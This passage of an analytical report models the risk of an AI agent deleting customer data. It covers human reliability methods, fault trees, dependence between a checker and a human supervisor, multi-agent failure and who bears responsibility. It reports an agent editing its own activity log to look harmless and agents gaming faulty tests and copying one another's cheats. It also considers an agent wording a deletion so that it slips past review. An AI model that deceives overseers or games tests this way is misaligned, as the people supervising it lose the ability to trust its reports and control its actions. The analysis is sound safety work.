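For a halt, the time available starts when the supervisor gets the first sign of trouble and ends when the data is gone. Suppose a deletion takes nine seconds, as at PocketOS, and the supervisor sees it begin but typically needs 30 seconds to stop it. With the spread that NRC recommends for control-room actions, the chance of stopping it in time is less than 1 in 100,000. Even a supervisor who typically needed only 12 seconds would be too late about 85% of the time. When Pt is close to 1, the error probability is also close to 1, however small Pc is. Better training in recognising dangerous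 commands would therefore not help the supervisor halt the deletion unless it also made them several times faster. Delaying approved deletions by an hour would reduce Pt to almost zero, but only if something alerted the supervisor early enough in that hour.

### Whether to adapt the methods

Analysts disagree about how much to change these methods for people who work with AI. Andreas Bye, who works on human performance in nuclear control rooms at the Norwegian research institute IFE, thinks that methods which start from the human can still be used, because their use depends on the person's role rather than on how engineers built the machine (*AI and Operational Boundaries*, 2026). The NRC likewise describes IDHEAS-ECA as technology neutral and suitable for any engineering system in which people have a role.

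Bye's argument is convincing for the first half of the analysis, because the table of five mental functions applies equally whether the changes come from an AI agent or a junior colleague. Some descriptions in IDHEAS-ECA also fit the supervisor well, such as noticing a bad sign that is not part of the task at hand, or an indicator that barely stands out from a crowded background. The argument is weaker for the numbers, because the person's role has changed. Bye also asks whether people can still step in after a long period of only monitoring, and whether there can be "human oversight without human insight".

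#### New factors

One proposal is to keep the human reliability methods and add factors to them. *AI Agents and Human Performance*, by Human Reliability, a British consultancy that analyses safety-critical tasks, suggests considering whether people can tell what the AI system is doing and why, how often it needs them to intervene, and whether it reports how confident it is. How often people need to intervene depends largely on the agent's reliability. Others would add the supervisor's trust. Bye points out that trust may not match reliability, since people may trust a system that is wrong and distrust one that is always right.

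These are sensible things to ask about, but the consultancy gives no multipliers for them. A factor of about 16 would close the gap between the SPAR-H estimate and Anthropic's result, but nobody knows how much of it is due to trust, the rarity of dangerous commands or the testers' lack of a stake in the work. The factor might also change during a session, since the odds of a miss in Anthropic's experiment were nearly four times as high after 50 or more prompts as early on.

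More factors don't necessarily make an estimate better. Boring notes that existing methods use from one factor to more than 50, and that it is unclear how much the longer lists have improved the analysis. Every new factor would also need its own data, and *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the field still suffers from scarce data and relies on expert judgement.

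#### One unit

A second approach is to analyse the person and the agent together. The consultancy recommends drawing a single map of the task that shows each step taken by the person or the AI system and the information that passes between them. It also recommends first finding out how people really work. In one intensive care unit, experienced nurses sometimes gave urgent, low-risk medicines without a prescription when no doctor was available. A prescribing system designed from the official rules would have prevented this.

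An air crash shows why separate analyses can mislead. In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri applied human reliability analysis to the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in 2019. A faulty sensor led the plane's software to push the nose down. The pilots stopped this by cutting power to the motor the software was using, but by then the plane was going too fast for them to adjust the tail by hand. When they switched the power back on, the software pushed the nose down again, and they could not recover.

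Restoring the power makes more sense as a response to what the software had already done than as an isolated mistake, and it also set the software off again. Jafarli and Al-Douri calculated error probabilities for the pilots' tasks, and the highest was for adjusting the tail by hand. They did not calculate any for the automation, which was conventional software. They say analysts still have to define the ways AI systems fail, estimate how often they fail, and connect this to the analysis of the people.

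The agent's and supervisor's mistakes are similarly connected at the company. The supervisor relies on the agent's summary, so a mistake by the agent can create the conditions for one by the supervisor. A joint map shows this connection, but a single failure probability for the pair would be less useful, because the company couldn't use it to decide whether to improve the agent or the prompt.

#### Local measurement

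The third option is to measure the company's own supervisor. This has precedent in nuclear practice, where the NRC tells analysts to estimate response times from simulator records and interviews with operators. Bye wants companies to test combinations of people and AI in simulation before using them. He also suggests what he calls a wild idea, having a language model give operators a random mixture of good and bad advice to keep them active. Bainbridge's warning about artificially raising a machine's failure rate also applies to this idea.

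A local measurement already includes the effects of trust, boredom and display quality, so none of them needs its own multiplier. But it applies only to the supervisor, prompts and agent that the company tested, and it can't predict how well a new display would work before somebody builds it. In principle, SPAR-H can predict this. Improving a display from "poor" to "nominal" should cut the odds of a miss to a tenth, which would reduce a miss probability of 0.86 to about 0.39. However, in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, people accepted as many wrong answers with the new display as with the old one. The study was small, and the old display may not have been "poor" in SPAR-H's sense, but a tenfold change in the odds should still have been noticeable.

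The company should use a measured miss probability in its fault tree and use the human reliability methods to decide what to measure and what to change. For example, if the table of five functions shows that its supervisor nearly always fails at detection, the company could test a prompt that lists the affected clinics. If it has to start before measuring anything, Anthropic's 0.86 is a safer provisional figure than 0.29.

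### Treating the agent as an operator

Parts of these methods also apply to the agent, which, like a person, reads information, interprets it, makes plans and carries them out. The five functions help to sort its mistakes. For example, the consultancy describes an AI system that was asked to find patterns in incident reports and returned hundreds of "glass-related incidents" that merely mentioned equipment with glass parts. The system found the right words but misread their meaning, so this was a failure of understanding. Some of the conditions also apply, since unclear instructions and unreliable information make mistakes more likely for agents as well as people.

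The nominal values and multipliers describe human beings, so they don't apply to AI agents. There is no reason to think that a language model makes a diagnostic error once in a hundred attempts or that a moderately complex task doubles the odds. An agent doesn't get tired at the end of a shift or suffer from heat and noise, but a change of wording that a person would hardly notice may affect it. A new version of the model may also respond to all these conditions differently.

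Human crews differ from one another, so a second crew may notice what the first one missed. But two copies of the same model have the same training and may share the same misunderstanding, even if one is checking the other. Human reliability analysts also normally assume that the operator is trying to do the job. That assumption failed in the AI Security Institute's incident, in which an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

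The analogy is also largely unnecessary. Analysts estimate human error from tables because they can't put the same operator through the same emergency a thousand times. The company can give the agent the same job as often as its budget allows, so it should count the agent's failures directly and use the vocabulary of human reliability only to describe them.

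## Combining the failures in a fault tree

The company now has a count of the agent's destructive proposals and a rough estimate of how many a supervisor would miss. To estimate the probability of losing data, an analyst also has to work out which failures must coincide and how likely each one is when the others have already happened. A fault tree shows which failures must coincide. The analyst can easily get the probabilities wrong by testing each barrier separately and multiplying the results, which assumes the failures are independent.

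### Building the tree

The analyst writes the loss at the top and asks what would be enough to cause it. They then ask the same about each answer, and stop at events for which the company has a number or could get one. The standard guide is the NRC's *Fault tree handbook* from 1981. For the invented company, the tree looks like this:

- Customer data is gone for good. (AND)
  - A destructive change removes the live data. (AND)
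    - **A**: The agent proposes a destructive change.
    - **C**: The checker allows it.
    - **S**: The supervisor approves it.
  - No usable copy exists. (OR)
    - **R**: The company tries to restore the data and fails.
    - **K**: The agent's credential also opens the backup, and the change deletes both.

Event K comes from the PocketOS accident, in which one token was enough to delete the database and the backups attached to it.

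A cut set is a combination of events that is enough to cause the loss. It is minimal if the loss no longer follows when any one of the events is taken away. To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst can treat AND as multiplication and OR as addition:

A × C × S × (R + K) = ACSR + ACSK

The tree therefore has two minimal cut sets, {A, C, S, R} and {A, C, S, K}. Both contain C and S, so a perfect checker or a perfect supervisor would prevent every loss in the tree. Perfect restoration would not, because the company would still lose data through the shared credential. Analysts look first for small cut sets, since a set with one event means that a single failure is enough to cause a loss. Both sets here have four events, which is reassuring only if the four are separate failures.

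At an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities, each conditional on the events before it having happened. Only one of the numbers can be a frequency, here ten proposals a year. At an OR gate with two independent events of probabilities R and K, the probability is 1 − (1 − R)(1 − K), the same formula that Xing and colleagues use to combine mistakes with running out of time. Suppose that restoring fails 5% of the time and that one credential in five also opens the backup. The probability that no usable copy exists is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.24. Adding the two probabilities gives 0.25, which double-counts the cases where both go wrong.

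### Why the miss probabilities don't multiply

In Anthropic's experiment, the testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and the checker missed 11.0%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss 9.5% (0.864 × 0.110). Anthropic also reported that the checker alone stopped 800 commands and the testers alone stopped 6. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
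|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both missed 110 commands, or 10.4%. This percentage and the ones below are calculated from Anthropic's counts, which are borrowed here for the invented company. Anthropic did not publish the percentages.

The difference between 9.5% and 10.4% matters because the checker on its own missed only 11.0%. If the mistakes were unrelated, adding the testers would have reduced the misses by 1.5 percentage points, but it reduced them by only 0.6.

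The fault tree should use the probability that the supervisor misses a command that the checker has also missed. The testers approved 110 of the 116 commands that the checker missed, or 94.8%, with a 95% interval of about 89% to 98%. They approved 85.4% of the commands that the checker blocked. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so the interval could be too narrow. If a few commands account for most of the 116 misses, the testers' results on them are weaker evidence about other commands.

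The most likely explanation is that some commands looked harmless to both the testers and the checker. Nothing suggests that the testers knew what the checker had decided, so trust in the checker probably played no part. It could play a part at the company, where the supervisor knows that every change in a prompt has already passed the checker, so the company's true figure could be even higher than 94.8%. The NRC has a newer model of dependence that covers such effects, in which an analyst asks how the first failure changes the conditions for the next action.

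Multiplying the miss rates is a much bigger mistake when the supervisor is good. Suppose a supervisor misses only 10% of dangerous commands when tested alone. Multiplying this by the checker's 11% gives a joint miss rate of 1.1%. But if the supervisor misses 55% of the dangerous commands that the checker allows, the joint miss rate is 6.1%, more than five times as high. A company that pays for a better supervisor therefore has more reason to test the supervisor and the checker on the same commands.

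### THERP's formulas for dependence

Often nobody has tested two barriers together. Swain's technique for human error rate prediction (THERP) has formulas for this situation. Swain and Guttmann illustrate dependence between checks with a person checking their own tax return. Someone who adds up a column from the top a second time may well misread the same 3 as an 8. Adding from the bottom makes the check more independent, and waiting a day makes the arithmetic almost fully independent. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, the person will probably misunderstand it the same way the next day. Similarly, a supervisor who checks a deletion by rereading the agent's summary may well repeat an earlier mistake.

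In the formulas, k is the probability of missing the problem when the task is done on its own. Each formula gives the probability of missing it when the previous check has failed.

| Dependence | Formula | If k is 1% | If k is 86.4%, as for the testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 1% | 86.4% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 6.0% | 87.1% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 15.1% | 88.4% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 50.5% | 93.2% |
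| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The three middle formulas move the error probability a twentieth, a seventh and half of the way from k to 1. Moving from zero to high dependence multiplies the error probability by about 50 for a nuclear operator who rarely makes mistakes, but it makes little difference for the testers, because they missed most of the commands anyway.

The observed 94.8% is closest to high dependence. It is also possible to calculate the degree of dependence directly, with a formula from Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. If the first check failed w times and both failed m times, then

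a = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k)) = (110 − 100.2) / 15.8 ≈ 0.62.

The testers' result is thus 62% of the way from independence to complete dependence. The interval of 89% to 98% corresponds to about 20% to 86% of the way, so the data rule out independence but don't establish which of THERP's levels applies.

According to Yang and Park, analysts have used the fractions of a twentieth, a seventh and a half unchanged for over four decades, though nobody documented a technical basis for them. Swain and Guttmann chose these fractions largely because they gave believable results in nuclear plants. They had first tried a quarter, a half and three-quarters, but found that even low dependence then gave results too far from independence.

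Yang and Park are trying to replace these fractions with measurements. They used records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor, and their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate is based on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials. Every pair they list had at least one joint failure, which pushes the estimates up. They call the analysis preliminary, and it seems too early to change the formulas because of it.

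Swain and Guttmann advised analysts to use real data on dependence instead of their formulas wherever such data existed. The company should follow that advice and use 94.8% until it has its own counts. The formulas are still useful for pairs of barriers that nobody has tested together, if only to see how much the answer depends on the level of dependence chosen.

### Giving the shared cause its own event

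Correcting the supervisor's probability gives the right total but doesn't show the reason for it. Analysts can instead put the common cause in the tree as a separate event. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind, which EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, finished in 2025. The analyst looks for a believable scenario in which one event would make several human actions fail together, then places that event under an OR gate beside each individual failure. Under the older approach, analysts had to review thousands or tens of thousands of combinations of errors.

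For the company, the story could be that a command looks harmless to anybody who reads only its text. Call this event H. Anthropic's counts fit exactly if H is true of 7.1% of the commands, and if the checker misses 4.2% of the others and the testers miss 85.4% of the others, independently:

0.071 + 0.929 × 0.042 × 0.854 ≈ 0.104

On this reading, about 65% of the checker's misses came from the shared cause, though other explanations would fit the same four counts, since commands presumably vary in how harmless they look. Two new cut sets appear, {A, H, R} and {A, H, K}, each with three events where the old ones had four. Adding another reviewer who reads the same text would do nothing about H, but showing the supervisor which records the command affects might help.

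EPRI's method doesn't transfer completely. As a shortcut, the analyst may give the shared event the lowest probability among the individual failures. Here that is the checker's 11%, and the tree would then show both barriers missing about 19% of the commands, which is impossible because the checker alone misses only 11%. The shortcut is harmless when the probabilities are tiny, as they usually are for nuclear operators. Peer reviewers in April 2026 found no fundamental flaws in the method, but asked for better documentation of how analysts identify the shared events.

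Thornsbury and colleagues also add an event to represent dependence that nobody has identified, which sets a minimum for the probability that a group of actions all fail. This would be a sensible precaution at the company, because if it added three AI reviewers that each missed 10% of destructive changes, someone would eventually multiply the three rates, as if the misses were independent, and conclude that only 1 in 1,000 gets through.

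### From ten proposals to a loss every four years

An event tree models the same failures forwards, starting with the agent's ten destructive proposals a year and following them past each barrier. The checker allows 1.10 of the ten, and the supervisor approves 1.04 of those.

| What happens to the proposal | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| The checker blocks it. | 10 × 0.890 | 8.90 |
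| The supervisor refuses it. | 1.10 × 0.052 | 0.06 |
| The agent deletes the data, and the company restores it. | 1.04 × 0.80 × 0.95 | 0.79 |
| The agent deletes the data, and restoring fails. | 1.04 × 0.80 × 0.05 | 0.04 |
| The agent deletes the data and the backup. | 1.04 × 0.20 | 0.21 |

The last two rows are losses, and together they come to 0.25 a year, or one every four years. If no credential gave access to both the live database and the backup, the rate would be 0.05 a year (1.04 × 0.05), or one loss in about 19 years. If losses occur independently, the chance of at least one in ten years is 92% with the shared credentials and 41% without them.

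The analyst can now change one part of the tree at a time.

| Arrangement | Losses a year | Average time between losses |
|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 0.25 | 4 years |
| No supervisor | 0.26 | 3.8 years |
| No checker | 2.07 | 6 months |
| Separate credentials | 0.052 | 19 years |
| Separate credentials and no supervisor | 0.055 | 18 years |

Removing the supervisor makes almost no difference, while separating the credentials cuts the losses by a factor of nearly five. The first result depends heavily on the testers' figures, and the company's own supervisor may be better. A supervisor who caught half of the destructive changes that the checker allowed would reduce the losses to 0.13 a year. To match the effect of separate credentials, the supervisor would have to catch about 80% of them, whereas the testers caught 5%.

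These results are imprecise because they rest on three destructive proposals in 3,000 actions. The true number of proposals per year could be anywhere from 2 to 29, which gives expected losses of 0.05 to 0.73 a year, or from one in 20 years to one every 16 months. If the proposals come in groups, the upper end rises to about 1.25 a year. The uncertainty about the testers matters far less. Using 89% or 98% in place of 94.8% changes the expected losses only to 0.24 or 0.26 a year.

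The 5% and the one in five are invented. To estimate them, a real company would have to practise restoring data and list what each credential gives access to. Once it had a range for each number, it could combine the ranges by simulation, as Murray and colleagues do. Multiplying all the worst values together would assume that the company was unlucky on every number at once.

The comparison between arrangements is much more certain than the totals, because every row in the table scales with the agent's failure rate. Separating the credentials cuts the losses by the same factor whether the agent makes 2 destructive proposals a year or 29, so the company can decide to do it now. But if the company can tolerate only one loss in fifty years, it doesn't yet know whether separate credentials would be enough, because the estimates with them range from one loss in about a century to one in less than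 seven years.

### When there are several agents

The tree models one agent. A company with twenty agents would probably run them all on the same model and let them read one another's work, and either choice can make the agents fail together.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how much agents copy each other's cheating. The agents got programming problems in which one test was wrong, so only code written to fool the test could pass. The instructions forbade such code and told the agents to report the problem. When working alone, 7% of the agents cheated, compared with 94% when a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted".

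For an example of how this could affect an AND gate, suppose one of the company's agents marks old records as obsolete, another deletes whatever is marked, and data is lost only if both break a rule. If each breaks a rule 7% of the time, independently of the other, data is lost 0.5% of the time. If the second agent breaks a rule in 94% of the cases where the first does, data is lost 6.6% of the time, about 13 times as often. The company's agents would not have these exact rates, but an analyst who had tested each agent alone could not detect the difference.

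Vaid also found that catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. This is a problem for the event tree because it treats a blocked proposal as finished, when a blocked proposal that other agents can read about may make the next one more likely. Vaid has not tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help. A warning from an honest agent helped, but mostly if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. When the warning came afterwards, 82% of the agents still cheated.

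In networks of 256 agents working on one programming problem, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends a lot on the task. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. Destructive proposals might spread less easily than these cheats, because cheating was the only way to pass the tests, while an agent normally gains nothing by deleting a clinic's records.

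Evidence from real incidents is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that picked up unwanted behaviour from a message board other agents had used. They probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so nobody can tell how much of their behaviour the board caused. The foundation thinks the same may be true of the AI Security Institute's incident.

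Agents can also fail together without any contact. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, calls this monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. The report distinguishes it from conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. The two need different remedies. Keeping the agents' records apart might reduce conformity, but it would not help when twenty copies of a model all mistake a clinic with no recent bookings for a closed one. The analyst should add that shared misunderstanding to the tree as a single event, as with the harmless-looking command. Reid and colleagues also caution that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group.

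### What the tree leaves out

The tree assumes that every destructive change has to get past the checker and the supervisor. If one destructive change in ten reached the database by an unscreened route, such as a forgotten token, the agent would carry out about one more deletion a year and the losses would nearly double. That route adds two minimal cut sets, {A, unscreened route, R} and {A, unscreened route, K}. Each has only three events, none of which is a mistake by the checker or the supervisor.

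The tree also assumes one attempt per proposal, but a blocked agent may try again in another form. If each attempt independently had a 10.4% chance of getting past both barriers, the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed is 28%. The real figure is probably lower, because a second attempt usually resembles the first. The company's count of ten a year already includes any repeated attempts in its log, but a stricter checker could make the agent retry more often.

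The tree has no event for failing to notice a deletion, so the 5% has to include deletions that nobody discovers in time. If the company measures the 5% by practising on deletions its engineers already know about, the result will be too low.

Silent defects, such as slightly wrong appointment times, are not in the tree and would need a separate one. The tree also does not account for the size of a loss, so losing one clinic's bookings counts the same as losing every customer's records. The testers' and the checker's results come from commands that nobody had designed to get past both. An agent trying to hide a deletion would choose its wording, and perhaps the time of day, so the company could not rely on the 10.4% figure.

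## Assigning responsibility

In the fault tree, giving the backup its own credentials cut the expected losses by a factor of nearly five, but nobody at the invented company is responsible for doing this. The supervisor's refusals made almost no difference, yet the log lists the supervisor's approval beside every change that ran. If a clinic loses its records, people will probably ask the supervisor to explain first.

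It helps to separate three questions: who must prevent the failure, who is to blame, and who pays. Prevention depends on who can act in future. Blame depends on what a person knew at the time and could reasonably have done. Payment can be due even when nobody is to blame, as when an employer compensates a customer for a mistake that any careful employee might have made. An analyst can help most with the first question, while managers, courts and legislators usually decide the other two.

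### Who must prevent the failure

Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of what the agent can and can't do, a sufficient view of its actions, control over its behaviour, and intervention in time. An analyst can turn these into a procedure:

1. List every control in the control structure and the fault tree, including any that nobody performs.
2. Write one person's name beside each control. A department's name is not enough, because everyone in it may assume that a colleague is doing the job.
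3. Check whether that person has the knowledge, the view, the control and the time to do it. A trial is better evidence than the person's own opinion.
4. If something is missing, supply it or give the duty to somebody who already has it.

For five of the invented company's controls, the result looks like this:

| Control | Holder | Knowledge | View | Control | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a destructive change | Supervisor | Partial: nobody mentions the checker's exceptions. | No: the prompt leaves out the records. | Yes | Only if few changes need a full check |
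| Halt a deletion that has started | Supervisor | Yes | No: nothing signals the mistake. | Partial: the database finishes what it has accepted. | No: a deletion can take seconds. |
| Grant exceptions to the checker | Manager | No: the manager doesn't hear about refusals. | No: the monthly report leaves out near misses. | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the agent's credentials out of the backup | Nobody | – | – | – | – |
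| Notice missing data | Nobody | – | – | – | – |

A supervisor who can't see the records can stop a bad deletion that looks harmless only by luck or by refusing nearly everything. The supervisor still looks responsible for preventing bad deletions, because the agent can't proceed without an answer.

The supervisor may also lack the time to check every change. Suppose it takes five minutes to open the records and check one change. Checking all 40 changes a day would take over three hours, which the supervisor doesn't have. If only four of the 40 delete anything, checking those takes twenty minutes. The company could make the supervisor responsible for deletions if the prompt identifies them and shows the affected records, and if a manager relieves the supervisor of twenty minutes of other work a day. Until then, whoever can change the prompt and the workload is responsible for deletions.

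Assigning responsibility may involve two organisations, the builder of an agent and the deployer that puts it to work. Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on part of a result and see the steps that produced it. They want deployers to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, inspect its records or contest its output, and to count this work as a formal part of the job. They also advise deployers to secure access to the relevant logs before adopting a product. A company that asks for the logs only after an accident depends on the vendor's willingness to share them.

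### Duties without a named holder

Even AI developers' published safety frameworks leave some of these names out. For their generic developer, Carlucci and colleagues also used systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), a method for checking a planned organisation for missing controllers, duties and feedback. They found four control actions that the public documents describe without saying who carries them out:

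- looking after the policy on access
- assessing catastrophic risks and producing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI system's work
- reporting incidents

The documents cover technical controls in much more detail, but they don't specify who writes the policy that each control enforces. This matters because a reviewer normally looks at one change at a time. Unless someone is responsible for the whole policy, nobody can see that fifty reasonable exceptions have made it much weaker.

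The documents also name someone who can temporarily expand a deployment before an audit, but nobody with the equivalent authority to reduce one. Such an organisation could expand an agent's use quickly, then take much longer to find out who may reverse the decision. The invented company can check for the same problem by asking who can revoke each permission the agent might be granted, and whether that person needs anyone's agreement.

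Carlucci and colleagues stress that the companies may have internal owners they have not disclosed. They find that outsiders can't verify these duties, and they consider this most serious for the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, which Californian law requires. An analyst inside a developer could quickly check by asking for four names.

### Responsibility gaps and crumple zones

Some philosophers think that no one can rightly be blamed for certain failures. *The Responsibility Gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the traditional view that people are responsible for a machine's conduct only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict what it will do. A machine that keeps learning while in use may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias argues that it would then be unjust to hold either of them responsible. The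 machine can't be held responsible either, so society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish warns of the opposite mistake, where blame for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over the automated system involved. She compares the nearest human operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her cases include the Three Mile Island accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Passi and Singh fear that the users of AI agents will end up in this position because organisations rely on these users as a safety mechanism without giving them the means to supervise the agents.

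Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2021) argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including demanding an explanation, and that some of these are still possible when a machine does something unexpected. A simpler argument, based on negligence, is that people who release a machine knowing that it is unpredictable are responsible for taking that risk, even if they could not foresee the particular accident.

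The negligence argument works well for the invented company. Its engineers can't predict which change will be destructive, but they expect about ten a year, so they can't call the next one unforeseeable. But if the company had taken every reasonable precaution and a clinic lost its records anyway, the company would be responsible for taking a reasonable risk, and it isn't obvious that it should be blamed for that. Those who believe in the responsibility gap will say that nobody is then to blame for a serious harm. Those who deny it can reply that this is also true of many accidents with ordinary machines, and that the clinic needs compensation more than it needs someone to blame. The two sides disagree partly about how much blame matters once the victim has been compensated.

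### The death in Tempe

A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, is a harder test for all three positions. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, had the job of watching the road and taking over if the system failed.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in turn, and each time it changed the classification it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber also hadn't designed it to expect pedestrians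 to cross away from a crosswalk.

The system registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take over. After that second, a crash was unavoidable, and Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking if it could only make a crash less severe. Vasquez had been looking down for about five seconds. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

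The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down for nearly a third of the time, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash.

It also listed failings at Uber that contributed:

- Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during tests, to avoid possible radar interference, without fully replacing them.
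- About five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators per car to one, who also had to enter notes on a tablet.
- Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos.
- There was no safety department, and the head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in safety management.

The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

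The NTSB's finding of "probable cause" does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but in 2020 they charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she admitted the lesser offence and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that a crash was inevitable with only one person in the car. The prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only". The defence also disputed what she was looking at, saying that she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If that is right, Uber's own communications distracted her from the road.

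Uber quickly reached a financial settlement with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, while the driver took the criminal blame. Uber was also able to make the changes that could prevent another such death. By the time testing resumed in December 2018, it had restored the second operator, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera system that sends an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

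Matthias's responsibility gap is hard to find in the Uber case, because both the danger and the need for a working brake were foreseeable. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of wrong classifications, but Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators sometimes met people crossing between crosswalks, and their training covered such crossings.

Elish's idea fits the prosecution better than it fits the driver. Prosecutors charged only the person nearest the machine, but Vasquez had more control than the people in a typical crumple zone. She knew the system, had a clear view of a lit road, and had a steering wheel, a brake and at least two seconds to act. She could have intervened by the four conditions, so it is reasonable to blame her to some extent. Her case also shows a weakness in the conditions, which cover what a person could do at a given moment but not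 whether people can keep doing it through hours in which nothing happens. Bainbridge and the NTSB both point out that people are very poor at this. A company that uses the conditions should therefore also test, late in a shift, whether the person who holds a duty can sustain it for the whole shift.

Those who deny that there is a responsibility gap have the strongest argument. Several parties shared responsibility for Herzberg's death, but the criminal courts considered only Vasquez's share. The company's supervisor has a stronger excuse than Vasquez did, because an attentive driver would have seen Herzberg, whereas an attentive supervisor looking at the prompt would still not see the records.

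### Does accountability make people more careful?

People may check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result, which is one practical reason to name a responsible person. The best evidence comes from 1990s research on automation bias, much of it for NASA. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable checked the automation's output more often and made fewer errors.

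In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report a flight simulator study in which telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt more accountable did perform better. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case a company couldn't get the same benefit by writing accountability into a job description.

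Imposed accountability did help in a later experiment. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes than the others, unless the researchers had made them accountable. But an aid that is wrong 40% of the time gives people frequent reasons to check it, and the company's agent gives its supervisor almost none.

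Stein concludes from this research that organisations should name the person responsible for each review, and that feeling responsible protects better than following a procedure. Naming someone is sensible and takes little effort, though the second conclusion is hard to put into practice.

Another option is to add a second person. Skitka tested this in *Automation*, a report for NASA, by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on a simplified flying task. A computer aid announced most events that needed a response, but it failed to announce six and gave six wrong instructions. The instruments were always right, and the students knew it. The students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. The pairs did no better than the individuals on either count.

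If two people each missed an average of 1.85 of six events independently, both would miss the same event only about 0.6 times. The pairs missed far more than this. One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. Another is the design of the experiment, in which both students watched the same screen, only the "pilot" could press the buttons, and the "co-pilot" also had 75 multiplication problems to do. The result therefore applies best to a second supervisor who glances at the same prompt between other jobs, and less to a reviewer who examines the records separately and decides before hearing the first answer.

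Telling the students that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Explaining automation bias to them helped a little. Those students followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students given the usual training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

In an earlier experiment in the same report, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it suggests a risk for the company. If the supervisor thinks the checker is responsible for catching dangerous changes, and the checker's owners think the supervisor is, nobody does the job. Writing down what the checker does not examine would at least remove one source of this confusion.

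### The law in late 2026

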